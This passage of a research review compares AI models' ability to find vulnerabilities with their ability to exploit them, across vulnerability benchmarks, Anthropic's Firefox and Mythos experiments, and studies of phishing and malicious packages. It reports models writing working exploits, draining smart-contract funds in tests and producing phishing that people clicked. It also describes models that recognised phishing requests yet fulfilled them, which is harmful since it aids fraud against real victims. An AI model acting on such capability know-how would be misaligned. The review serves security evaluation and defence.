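That is reasonable, but a system that narrows the search will also pass the model many safe functions, so the model needs the specificity that most of these models lacked. The OpenBSD prompt included a hint to consider numbers wrapping round, which is central to that vulnerability. The hint in the FreeBSD prompt was weaker. The number of functions tested matters more than the number of runs, since 18 runs on one function are little evidence of how a model will do on another.

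To test his reply, Fort built a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*. A cheap model first summarises a file, then lists possible vulnerabilities, and then reviews each one several times, using text searches of the rest of the code. He ran the scanner with six models on the whole 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD vulnerability. It found the vulnerability in 13 of 18 runs and did not flag the repaired version in 17 of 18.

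Three models took part in both of Fort's FreeBSD experiments, which allows a closer comparison.

| GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3 32B | Vulnerable version caught | Repaired version left alone | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated function, single query | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 14 of 18 |
| Whole file, scanner | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 14 of 18 |

The scanner made these models more cautious without making them more accurate. That is still an achievement, because it had to search a whole file with no hint about where to look. However, "left alone" means only that the scanner did not report this particular vulnerability, so the score leaves out any other false alarms in the same file.

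Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's internal review. He used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 findings with the highest confidence. Some were real bugs, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one of them. He doesn't report what share of the hundreds were false. He also says the scanner would probably miss many of the vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

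Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, reached a more negative conclusion in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It asked five models eight times each to find the vulnerability in the whole file. For FreeBSD, only two of the 40 runs put the right function first, both by GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that function in seven of its eight runs, but only after naming something else. For OpenBSD, one of the 40 runs put the right function first.

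When Semgrep gave Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the FreeBSD function alone, they "identified" it in all eight runs. Naming it was easy because they were shown no other function, and Gemini was credited without explaining the detail of the overflow that the other two explained. Still, Semgrep's claim that no model finds these vulnerabilities without "extremely revealing hints" is too strong given its own results on the isolated function. Semgrep scored the models on vulnerable code, so its test doesn't show how often they would wrongly flag safe code.

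Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models* reports better results with a coding agent. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD finding, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, for less than $30 per file. Both models got only partial results on FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Part of the disagreement with Semgrep may come from scoring, since Semgrep counted a correct finding ranked second as a near miss.

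The most informative repeat is clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, because its author read the false alarms as well as looking for the target vulnerability. He ran AISLE's scanner on the FreeBSD subsystem that contains it, about 50 files and 20,000 lines, using two models that fit on a home computer. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner produced 30 findings, of which one was a real defect but not the target. With GPT-OSS-20B, it produced 21 findings, and none was the target.

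Single runs of the scanner were unreliable, including on the patched pair. Gemma first missed the vulnerability because it hallucinated a length check, but it found the flaw in all 17 later scans of that file. GPT-OSS-20B's finding survived the internal review in 11 of 14 further attempts. On the patched pair, four of five local set-ups told the two versions apart. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, wrongly flagged the repaired version, then cleared it in all six later runs.

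Re-running did not reduce the false alarms, so clearbluejar added a stage where the same model had to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could supply the input. This cut Gemma's 30 findings to five and GPT-OSS-20B's 21 to four. The real vulnerability was not among Gemma's original 30, so he fed it in separately, and the new stage kept it all five times. Someone still had to check the remaining findings by hand. Anthropic's system for Mythos Preview avoided much of that work by confirming memory errors with a crash detector, so fewer verdicts depended on the model's judgement.

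## Finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, in benchmarks and in real software

A model that judges isolated functions badly may still find real vulnerabilities if it can run the program and test its suspicions. Two benchmarks measure how well agents that can do this find, exploit and repair vulnerabilities, and in both, finding them was the main difficulty. In Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser, by contrast, a model found vulnerabilities readily but almost never managed to exploit them.

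### Two benchmarks with three tasks each

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities from 25 open-source systems. Outside researchers had reported each one for a reward (a "bug bounty") of $10 to $30,485. One was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where any user could delete another customer's project because the code never checked who owned it.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a similar benchmark for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital money on a blockchain. The vulnerabilities in the benchmark come from 40 security audits.

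| Benchmark and mode | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, Detect | The code, the running system and logins | An exploit that works now but fails once a recorded vulnerability is repaired, or that visibly damages the system |
| BountyBench, Exploit | The same, plus the bug report and a set goal | An exploit that reaches the goal, but not on the repaired version |
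| BountyBench, Patch | The same as Detect, plus a description of the vulnerability | The known exploit fails and the system's tests still pass |
| EVMbench, Detect | The contracts' code | The share of known vulnerabilities named in a written report |
| EVMbench, Patch | The contracts' code | The known exploits fail and the original tests still pass |
| EVMbench, Exploit | Contracts running on a private test blockchain | The share of the target money that the agent drains |

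BountyBench and EVMbench both have Detect and Exploit modes, but the tasks differ. In Detect mode, BountyBench agents have to find a vulnerability and write an exploit for it, while EVMbench agents only have to describe what they find. But in Exploit mode, BountyBench agents get a full report of the vulnerability, while EVMbench agents have to find one themselves unless the researchers add hints.

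Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents, with up to three attempts at each task.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
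| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Every agent did far worse at Detect than at the other two tasks. Detect requires both finding a vulnerability and exploiting it, so its score is the product of the success rates at those two steps. Codex CLI with o3 scored 12.5% on Detect and 47.5% on Exploit, where the vulnerability is described to the agent. If it exploited the vulnerabilities it found at the same 47.5% rate, it found one in about 26% of the Detect tasks (0.125 ÷ 0.475). This estimate is rough because the Exploit task also sets a specific goal, but it still suggests that finding vulnerabilities is the larger obstacle.

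Zhang and colleagues found that telling the agents only the general category of the weakness also helped, raising the total bounties for the vulnerabilities they detected from $9,700 to $18,705.

Whether an agent was better at exploiting or repairing vulnerabilities depended on its tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired more than it exploited in Claude Code, which has tools for editing files, but exploited more than it repaired in the custom agent, which could only run terminal commands. Codex CLI with o3 refused on safety grounds in 14.1% of cases, so its Exploit score doesn't measure ability alone.

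According to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, Claude Opus 4.6 had EVMbench's best score on Detect (45.6%), and GPT-5.3-Codex had the best scores on Patch (41.5%) and Exploit (72.2%). OpenAI gives GPT-5.3-Codex's Exploit score as 71.0%, up from 33.3% for GPT-5, which it had released about six months earlier.

These figures seem to show that agents exploit more vulnerabilities than they find, even though an agent has to find a vulnerability before exploiting it. One reason is that Detect mode covers 120 vulnerabilities, while Exploit mode covers a curated subset of 24. Another, according to OpenAI, is that the agent has a clear goal in Exploit mode and can keep trying until it has drained the funds, while in Detect mode agents sometimes stop after reporting a single problem.

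The EVMbench paper concludes that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". Its best evidence comes from giving GPT-5.2 hints. When told which mechanism was broken, the model repaired 90.2% of the vulnerabilities, about the same as the best BountyBench agents, which were also told what to repair. The same kind of hint raised its Exploit score from 62.5% to 76.4%, and further hints about the grading raised it to 95.8%.

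The Detect score measures only sensitivity. OpenAI says it can't reliably tell whether an extra finding is a false alarm or a real vulnerability that the human auditors missed, so false alarms don't lower an agent's score. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found at least four vulnerabilities labelled highly severe that nobody could exploit in practice.

### Smart-contract attacks after the models' release

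The audits behind EVMbench were public, and about 36 of the 40 date from before August 2025, so the training data of newer models may include the vulnerabilities. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the Detect and Exploit tests with more agents and added 22 real thefts that took place after all the tested models had been released.

Each new Exploit task started from a copy of the blockchain as it was just before a theft, and the agent had six hours. An attempt counted only if it would have made a net profit.

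| Agent | EVMbench, detected | EVMbench, exploited | New incidents, detected | New incidents, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 58.3% | 13 of 20 | 0 of 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 61.1% | 11 of 20 | 0 of 22 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 41.4% | 13 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | Not tested | 9 of 21 | 0 of 22 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro also exploited none of the new incidents, which makes 110 failures in 110 attempts. The same agents had exploited more than they detected on EVMbench, but on the new incidents they detected more than they exploited. Peng and colleagues say this directly contradicts the claim that discovery is the bottleneck.

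That conclusion goes a little too far. The agents received no hints, so they had to find the vulnerability again in each Exploit run. Peng and colleagues report that the agents typically spent most of their time reading code and querying the blockchain without settling on a strategy. Some of the 110 failures may therefore have occurred because the agent didn't find the vulnerability. But the four agents in the table had named the vulnerability in more than half of their Detect runs. They are unlikely to have missed it in every Exploit run, so turning a known flaw into a profitable theft must also have been a serious obstacle.

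Models may have scored higher on EVMbench's Exploit tasks partly because they remembered the old audits. Memory doesn't explain the Detect scores well, though, since those were higher on the incidents that no model could have read about. The vulnerabilities in the new tasks may have been easier to detect because each task had only one, and harder to exploit because the contracts depended on other live contracts. Most agents had only one run per task, so small differences between their scores mean little.

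A model's score on one task was also a poor guide to its score on the other. On the original EVMbench tasks, Gemini 3 Pro came last at detecting, with 16.7%, but joint fourth at exploiting, with 45.8%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, detected about twice as many vulnerabilities (35.0%) but exploited fewer (32.0%).

### Exploiting a vulnerability that the agent is given

In *Good News for Script Kiddies* (2025), Jin, Fu and Li tested five models, including GPT-4o, on five classroom exercises in exploit writing. They renamed the variables and functions in the code so that the models couldn't rely on remembered solutions. None of the models wrote a working exploit, though GPT-4o usually made only one or two mistakes. The researchers suspected that the models had learned what attacks look like but not how they work, though they didn't test this.

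A year later, the strongest models could exploit some vulnerabilities in real software. In ExploitGym, the agent starts with an input that triggers the vulnerability, so the benchmark leaves out most of the work of finding it. Wang and colleagues collected 898 vulnerabilities, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code), and 193 are in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). To succeed, the agent has to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and retrieve a secret that only such code can reach.

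In the main test, agents had two hours per task, and the researchers switched off some standard defences. They then turned those defences back on and repeated the tasks in which agents had succeeded.

| Model | Exploited the given vulnerability | Retrieved the secret by any route | Exploited the given vulnerability with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
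| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 11 | 0 |

Even the best model, Mythos Preview, exploited only 17% of the 898 vulnerabilities it was given. That somewhat understates its ability, because some of them may be impossible to exploit and nobody knows which. When given six hours per task, it kept exploiting more vulnerabilities well after the two-hour mark, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

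GPT-5.5 retrieved the secret 90 times, and Mythos Preview 69 times, through a vulnerability other than the one they were given (second column). Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the original. In a few cases it decided that the original was not exploitable and looked for another. In these runs at least, finding another vulnerability was easier than exploiting the one supplied.

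A model's judgement about whether a vulnerability is exploitable can end an attempt too soon. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early because they judged the vulnerability unexploitable. Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for the older Opus 4.6, and succeeded less than half as often. Some of these judgements may have been correct, but many were probably too pessimistic, since other models exploited far more of the same vulnerabilities.

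ExploitGym also tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 as judges of whether an exploit had used the intended vulnerability. Each model received the exploit, a description of the vulnerability and the full record of the agent's work. On 58 cases that experts had labelled, 30 "yes" and 28 "no", GPT-5.5 was right every time. Opus 4.6 was right on 56, and its two errors were accepting exploits that used unrelated flaws (100% sensitivity, 93% specificity).

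Opus 4.6 could write an exploit for only 15 of 898 vulnerabilities, so here it was much better at judging exploits than at producing them. But the judging task was easier than deciding whether unfamiliar code is vulnerable, because Opus 4.6 only had to identify which vulnerability the exploit used, and the record showed each step that the other agent took.

### Firefox with two successive models

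*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 new vulnerabilities in Firefox within two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth as many as it fixed in all of 2025. Firefox is one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs. Because the vulnerabilities were new, the model couldn't have memorized them from its training data.

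The model found the first vulnerability in about 20 minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and reported it, the model had produced another 50 inputs that crashed the browser in different ways. In total, it scanned nearly 6,000 files, and the team sent Mozilla 112 reports.

The researchers then gave the same model the vulnerabilities and asked it to exploit them. It had to read and write a file on the target machine, as an attacker would. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000, and two succeeded. Both exploits worked only in a test environment without some of Firefox's defences, most importantly the sandbox, which limits the damage a compromised part of the browser can do.

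Ben Asher and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them", but they predicted that this gap was unlikely to last very long.

It lasted about a month on this test. In April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, repeated the exploit experiment with Anthropic's next model, Mythos Preview, again without the sandbox. The model wrote working exploits in 181 attempts and gained partial control of the program in 29 more.

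Two sets of third-party notes on Mythos Preview's system card, the developer's published report on the model's abilities and risks, describe the repeat in more detail. According to *Firefox 147*, the model received 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had discovered. *Section 3* adds that it had five attempts per category, or 250 in all. On that count, Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of its attempts, compared with less than about 1% of a similar number for Opus 4.6.

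The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not the number of different vulnerabilities the model exploited. If a few vulnerabilities were much easier than the rest, an agent could have relied on those repeatedly, as agents did when they strayed from the assigned vulnerability in ExploitGym. The comparison between the two models is still striking, because Anthropic developed both and the weaker model had found the vulnerabilities itself. On this test, Anthropic's best model went from almost never being able to exploit what it found to usually being able to do so.

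### From a crash to control of the program

Another Anthropic test measures how far a model gets on its own. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They graded each run's worst crash on a five-level scale, from a basic crash at level 1 to complete control of what the program does at level 5.

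| Level | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, each | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 to 175 | 595 for levels 1 and 2 together |
| 2 | About 100 | Included above |
| 3 | 1 | A handful for levels 3 and 4 together |
| 4 | 0 | Included above |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview produced a little more than twice as many crashes at the lowest two levels as either older model. At the top level it produced ten, while the older models produced none. The relative gain was therefore larger in exploiting vulnerabilities than in finding them, as in the Firefox experiment.

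Yet the gap was in the same direction here, with Mythos Preview causing about 60 low-level crashes for every program it took over completely. Its 10 out of 7,000 doesn't measure how often the model can exploit a vulnerability it knows about, because some crashes can't be exploited further and each run had to find the vulnerability as well as develop an exploit for it.

Individual cases also show that Mythos Preview found more vulnerabilities than it could exploit. It found a way for a customer's virtual machine to write into its host's memory, across the kind of barrier that cloud providers rely on to keep customers apart, but it couldn't turn this into a working exploit. In the video library FFmpeg, it found a 16-year-old vulnerability that the researchers thought would be hard to exploit. But it wrote an exploit without human help for the FreeBSD vulnerability that small models had recognised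 in isolation. That exploit gave an attacker with no password full control of the machine.

The search that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD vulnerability took about 1,000 runs, cost just under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the vulnerability cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

### Crash detectors as judges

In Anthropic's system, the agent reads the code, suspects a bug, runs the program to test for it, and submits either a report with a proof of concept or a statement that it found nothing. AddressSanitizer then determines whether a reported memory error is real. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 of the Firefox reports were genuine bugs, and that they had seen no false alarms in their work on FFmpeg.

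This removes most of the false alarms described in the previous section, because a crash detector discards every suspected bug that doesn't cause a crash. The model can be wrong often and still be useful, as long as it is sometimes right and each test uses few resources.

"Finding" vulnerabilities here was a generation task, because Opus 4.6 had to produce inputs that crashed Firefox, and the tool was used to judge the results. Opus 4.6 was better at discovery than at exploitation, but that result compares two kinds of production. It is little evidence of how well the model would have told vulnerable code from safe code without the tool.

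A crash detector can confirm that a memory error occurred, but not that the error matters for security. Mozilla encouraged the team to send every crash, even when the team wasn't sure it mattered, and the 112 reports contained 22 vulnerabilities by Anthropic's count. The detector would also fail to catch Lunary's missing ownership check, because deleting someone else's project doesn't cause a crash.

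A separate copy of Mythos Preview reviewed each report and filtered out reports of real but trivial bugs. Professional security contractors then checked 198 of the reports by hand. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

This is better evidence of good judgement than the crash counts, since no tool can measure severity automatically. But the contractors saw only reports that had survived the earlier filters, so their agreement doesn't show how many serious vulnerabilities the model had dismissed or missed. Carlini and colleagues also don't say how the ratings were distributed. If nearly all the reported vulnerabilities were highly severe, a model that always answered "high" would have agreed with the experts almost as often. Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because developers had fully patched less than 1% of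 the vulnerabilities.

### Why the results point in different directions

Claude Opus 4.6 took part in most of these experiments, so its scores show how much the result depends on the task.

| Exploit task | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| EVMbench contracts, as re-evaluated | 58.3% of the available score |
| New smart-contract thefts | 0 of 22 |
| ExploitGym, some defences off | 15 of 898 |
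| Firefox, no sandbox | 2 of several hundred attempts |

Results vary partly because agents start with different information. BountyBench's Detect mode requires an agent to both find and exploit a vulnerability, so it will nearly always look harder than Exploit mode, whether the model is worse at finding or at exploiting. A fair comparison would score finding on its own, then give every agent the same vulnerabilities and score exploitation.

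But differences in how much information the model had can't explain all the results in the table. Opus 4.6 got more help in ExploitGym and the Firefox experiment than in EVMbench, because it had an input that already triggered the vulnerability, yet it did far worse in them.

The bigger difference is how far the agent has to go from triggering a vulnerability to gaining something from it. In Lunary, the request that demonstrates the flaw also deletes the project, so the proof of concept and the exploit are almost the same. Many flaws in smart contracts are similar, and a contract always responds the same way to the same sequence of transactions, which makes it easy to experiment on. After causing a crash in a browser or an operating system, the agent may still have to overcome several defences, and in the Linux kernel, other activity on the machine makes the program's memory hard to predict.

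Defences widen the gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, because they make a vulnerability harder to exploit but no harder to spot in the code. When Wang and colleagues switched defences back on in ExploitGym, 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and all of Opus 4.6's stopped working. Even when the Firefox team removed the most important defence, Opus 4.6 still failed to exploit vulnerabilities almost every time.

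An agent's score also depends on whether it must find one vulnerability or all of them. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench* that an attacker needs only one vulnerability, while a defender has to find and repair them all. If a program has three vulnerabilities and an agent has an independent 50% chance of finding each, the agent would have an 87.5% chance of finding at least one and a 12.5% chance of finding all three.

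- chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%
- chance of finding all three = 0.5³ = 12.5%
- average share found = 50%

The same search could therefore earn a score of 87.5%, 50% or 12.5%. EVMbench has an average of three known vulnerabilities per audit and scores the share found. In the re-evaluation, Opus 4.6 found 47.5% of all vulnerabilities, but it found at least one vulnerability in 30 of the 40 audits (75%). An attacker would care about the second figure. EVMbench's Exploit tasks contain only 1.5 vulnerabilities on average, so an agent that stops after one success loses less of the score there than in Detect mode.

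Nobody has a complete list of Firefox's vulnerabilities, so Opus 4.6 was not penalized for those it missed. It found 22 in nearly 6,000 files and produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, so its rate of finds per file was not far from its rate of exploits per attempt. The claim that it was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them is based mainly on the number of useful results and their cost. Ben Asher and colleagues estimate that finding a vulnerability cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

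Agents can also check their progress more easily on some tasks than on others. Ben Asher and colleagues found that Claude works best when a reliable tool can check whether it has succeeded, because it can then keep trying. A crash detector does this for memory errors, and an account balance does it for thefts from smart contracts. An auditor listing vulnerabilities has no such check and must judge when the list is complete. The feedback in EVMbench therefore favours exploiting, whereas in Firefox both finding and exploiting bugs could be checked automatically, and the remaining gap reflected how hard the exploit was.

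### Later models

In July 2026, a comparison of two models of the same generation again showed a gap between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Claude Opus 5 was almost as good as Claude Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities in Anthropic's test on open-source projects, but well behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 describes the same gap.

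The blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* adds detail from the card. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 had nearly as many partial successes as Mythos 5, but its number of full successes was only about halfway between those of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5. In ExploitGym, it performed close to Mythos 5 with a two-hour limit but fell behind with a six-hour limit. This suggests that Opus 5 can often begin an exploit but has trouble completing longer ones. Mythos 5.1, released in September, also substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both tests, according to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 system card.

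Agents can now find and repair many vulnerabilities without being told what is wrong. In CWE-bench, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inserted new vulnerabilities into real open-source projects and gave agents only the code and a description of the threats it faces. A repair passed if it stopped all the prepared exploits without breaking the software.

| Agent | Success in one attempt | At least one success in four attempts |
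|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% |

An agent can't pass any of these 250 tasks without first finding the vulnerability, so discovery is no longer the near-total obstacle it was in BountyBench. But inserted vulnerabilities may be easier to spot than ones that have survived years of review. Agents also never had to write an exploit, so the scores don't show whether they are better at finding vulnerabilities or at exploiting them. The success rates may slightly understate the ability of models with strict safety filters, because refusals counted as failures.

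A repair can pass the test by stopping the known exploits and still leave another way in, as some of the patches in CyberGym did. A repair agent's work therefore needs more checking than an exploit writer's.

Anthropic attributes the rise in all these abilities to a shared cause. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit vulnerabilities, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. They say the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities. The Opus 5 system card similarly says that any skill in security probably reflects general progress, because Anthropic did not train the model specifically for such tasks.

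Anthropic is well placed to know what it trained for, but neither document describes an experiment that isolates the cause, such as training otherwise identical models with and without a particular kind of data. The scores fit the claim only loosely. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor at both finding and exploiting, as expected if they share a cause, but it nearly matched Mythos 5 at only one of them. General progress may raise the two abilities by different amounts, which matters for any attempt to remove one and keep the other.

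## Writing attacks and recognising them

An attack doesn't need a vulnerability. On 31 March 2026, attackers added code to litellm, a popular Python package (ready-made code that programmers download and build on). The added code collected cloud passwords and access keys. It did what the attackers wanted, so it may have contained no mistakes. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 40,000 affected downloads.

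The false alarms that models raised on repaired functions are a poor guide to how well they spot attacks, because recognising an attack is a different task from finding a vulnerability. A model judging whether code is vulnerable has to work out what the program would permit, including on inputs nobody has sent. To recognise an attack, it has to work out what a message or program does, or what the person behind it intends. Code can be vulnerable without being malicious, as the 24-byte function is, and code that steals passwords is malicious even if no outsider could break into it.

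Recognising an attack doesn't require ruling out every possible input, but a program's behaviour may not reveal its purpose. For example, a backup tool and a program that steals data both read files and send them to another computer. The difference is whether the owner agreed, and the code may not show that.

### Phishing that the same model wrote and judged

A phishing message tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, revealing a password or sending money. Few studies test one model as both the writer and the judge of such messages. *Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reviews 56 studies and classifies only seven as covering both generation and defence. Even in those seven, the writer and the judge may be different systems.

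Two early studies tested models on both writing phishing emails and recognising them. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, emailed 112 people recruited at a university and counted how many clicked the link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, ran a similar experiment with 101 people and newer models.

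| Who wrote the email | Clicks in 2023 | Clicks in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing, for comparison | 19–28% | 12% |
| Language model alone | 30–44% (GPT-4) | 54% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| People following expert rules | 69–79% | 54% |
| Language model with human help | 43–81% | 56% |

The lower 2023 figures include everyone who was sent an email, and the higher ones exclude people who never responded to the study.

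In 2023 the model's email did clearly worse than the one people wrote, and in 2024 the two did equally well. That comparison is rough because each group in 2024 had about 25 people, which makes each percentage uncertain by around 20 points either way. The AI system had also searched the web and tailored its email to each recipient, while the human experts sent everyone in their group the same email.

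In the 2023 study, four models also judged 20 emails, four of them legitimate. When the researchers asked what each email was for, Claude, the best judge, recognised the purpose of only one of the four written by GPT-4. When they asked how likely each was to be suspicious, Claude flagged all four. A model may therefore be able to recognise phishing but fail to do so until someone raises the possibility. But Google's Bard often became more suspicious each time the researchers repeated the question, until it was certain that even harmless emails were suspect.

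The 2024 study comes closest to testing one model in both roles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how suspicious 381 emails were and flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing emails, missing ten. These included 53 everyday phishing emails taken from online databases, of which it flagged 81%, also missing ten. All its misses must therefore have been everyday phishing emails, which gives the following counts.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
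|---|---|---|
| Sent to participants, written by Claude, some with human edits | 51 | 51 |
| Written by Claude for invented people | 50 | 50 |
| Written by four other models for invented people | 200 | 200 |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 9 |
| Everyday phishing | 53 | 43 |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0 |

Claude wrote emails that persuaded about half of their recipients to click, and it recognised every one of them as suspicious. In this case, the model could judge the attacks it produced. Tsui, by contrast, found that models have a blind spot for errors in their own unfinished answers. The results may differ because Claude received its emails as new material and was asked directly whether they were suspicious.

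The specificity is much less certain than the sensitivity. A judge that wrongly flagged 10% of legitimate mail would still have a 15% chance of flagging none of 18 legitimate emails. The legitimate emails came from the researchers' own inboxes, so they weren't matched to the phishing. A fairer test would pair a fake invitation to join a research project with a real one, much as vulnerable code can be paired with its patched version. Claude often cited the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and such a test would show how much it relied on the address and how much on the text.

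*The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) provides better material for such a test. It uses language models to create 23,100 variants of real emails, labelled as phishing, spam or valid. Because the valid emails are also machine-written, a detector can't succeed just by recognising a language model's style.

The 2024 results wouldn't show whether Claude judged phishing emails better than it wrote them, even if it had never mistaken a legitimate email for phishing. Its writing score was the share of people who clicked, and its judging score was the share of emails it labelled correctly. A convincing email gets no click if the recipient never opens it. Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity, so the click rates probably understate how convincing the emails were.

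Click rates are also difficult to collect, because researchers have to deceive people to get them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) avoided attacking real targets on ethical grounds and instead had participants rate emails. Each participant saw two harmless emails and either three written by a language model or three real phishing emails. The ratings measure how convincing an email looks, but not whether anyone would act on it.

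Later models have also done well as detectors. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o judged 95% of a balanced set of emails correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Grok-3 88%. In a second set, only 10% of the emails were phishing, so false alarms counted for more. GPT-4o with a simple prompt had the best F1 score on that set, 0.864. Grok-3's F1 fell by 0.23 when the researchers replaced the simple prompt with a more rigid template.

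### Requests that models recognise but still carry out

A more recent study, *GuardPhish* (Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi, 2026), used the same open models as both judges and writers, but had them judge requests for phishing content, not finished messages. The researchers collected 70,015 requests, about half of them for phishing, and had five models label each one as phishing or legitimate. They then gave these models and three others 800 phishing requests for web pages, emails, text messages and phone scripts, and counted how often the result was ready to use.

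| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Requests that led to usable phishing content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.1% | 74.0% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.0% | 94.6% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98.9% | 93.6% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96.0% | 94.2% | 73% |
| Phi-3 14B | 99.2% | 79.3% | 86% |

The last column averages the four kinds of content. Phi-3 fulfilled 86% of the phishing requests as a writer, though it missed only 0.8% of them as a judge. If the 800 requests were typical, it must have fulfilled at least 85% of the phishing requests even though it could recognise them as phishing.

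Mishra and colleagues call this an "enforcement gap", meaning a gap between what a model recognises and what it refuses. The last column therefore measures willingness as well as ability. Llama gave few substantive answers of any kind to these requests, so its 15% doesn't mean that it writes phishing badly. The study can't show whether the models are better at writing or at judging, but it does show that being able to recognise a malicious request may do nothing to stop a model from helping.

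The sensitivity and specificity also overstate the models' accuracy. The study treated a label as correct if at least three of the five models chose it, and human experts decided only the 4% of cases that the models left unsettled. A mistake shared by most of the models therefore counted as correct. The instructions favoured sensitivity over specificity by telling the models to answer "phishing" when in doubt. Many of the false alarms were requests for advice on spotting phishing, which use the same vocabulary as requests for help with phishing.

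### Malicious packages and malware logs

Models also find most malicious packages, though often with many false alarms. Ryan and colleagues tested 13 models on one file each from 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, using five prompt styles and up to three randomness settings. Models missed more than half of the malicious files in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and setting, but in 51% of combinations most of the files they flagged were harmless.

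GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes, with an average F1 of 0.99. The other twelve models averaged between 0.40 and 0.70, and the prompt often mattered more than the model. Gemma 4 31B had a perfect score when simply asked for a verdict, but only 0.15 when the prompt made it explore several lines of reasoning. Flagging all 103 files would have scored about 0.18, and eleven of the 13 models scored about the same when the prompt included worked examples.

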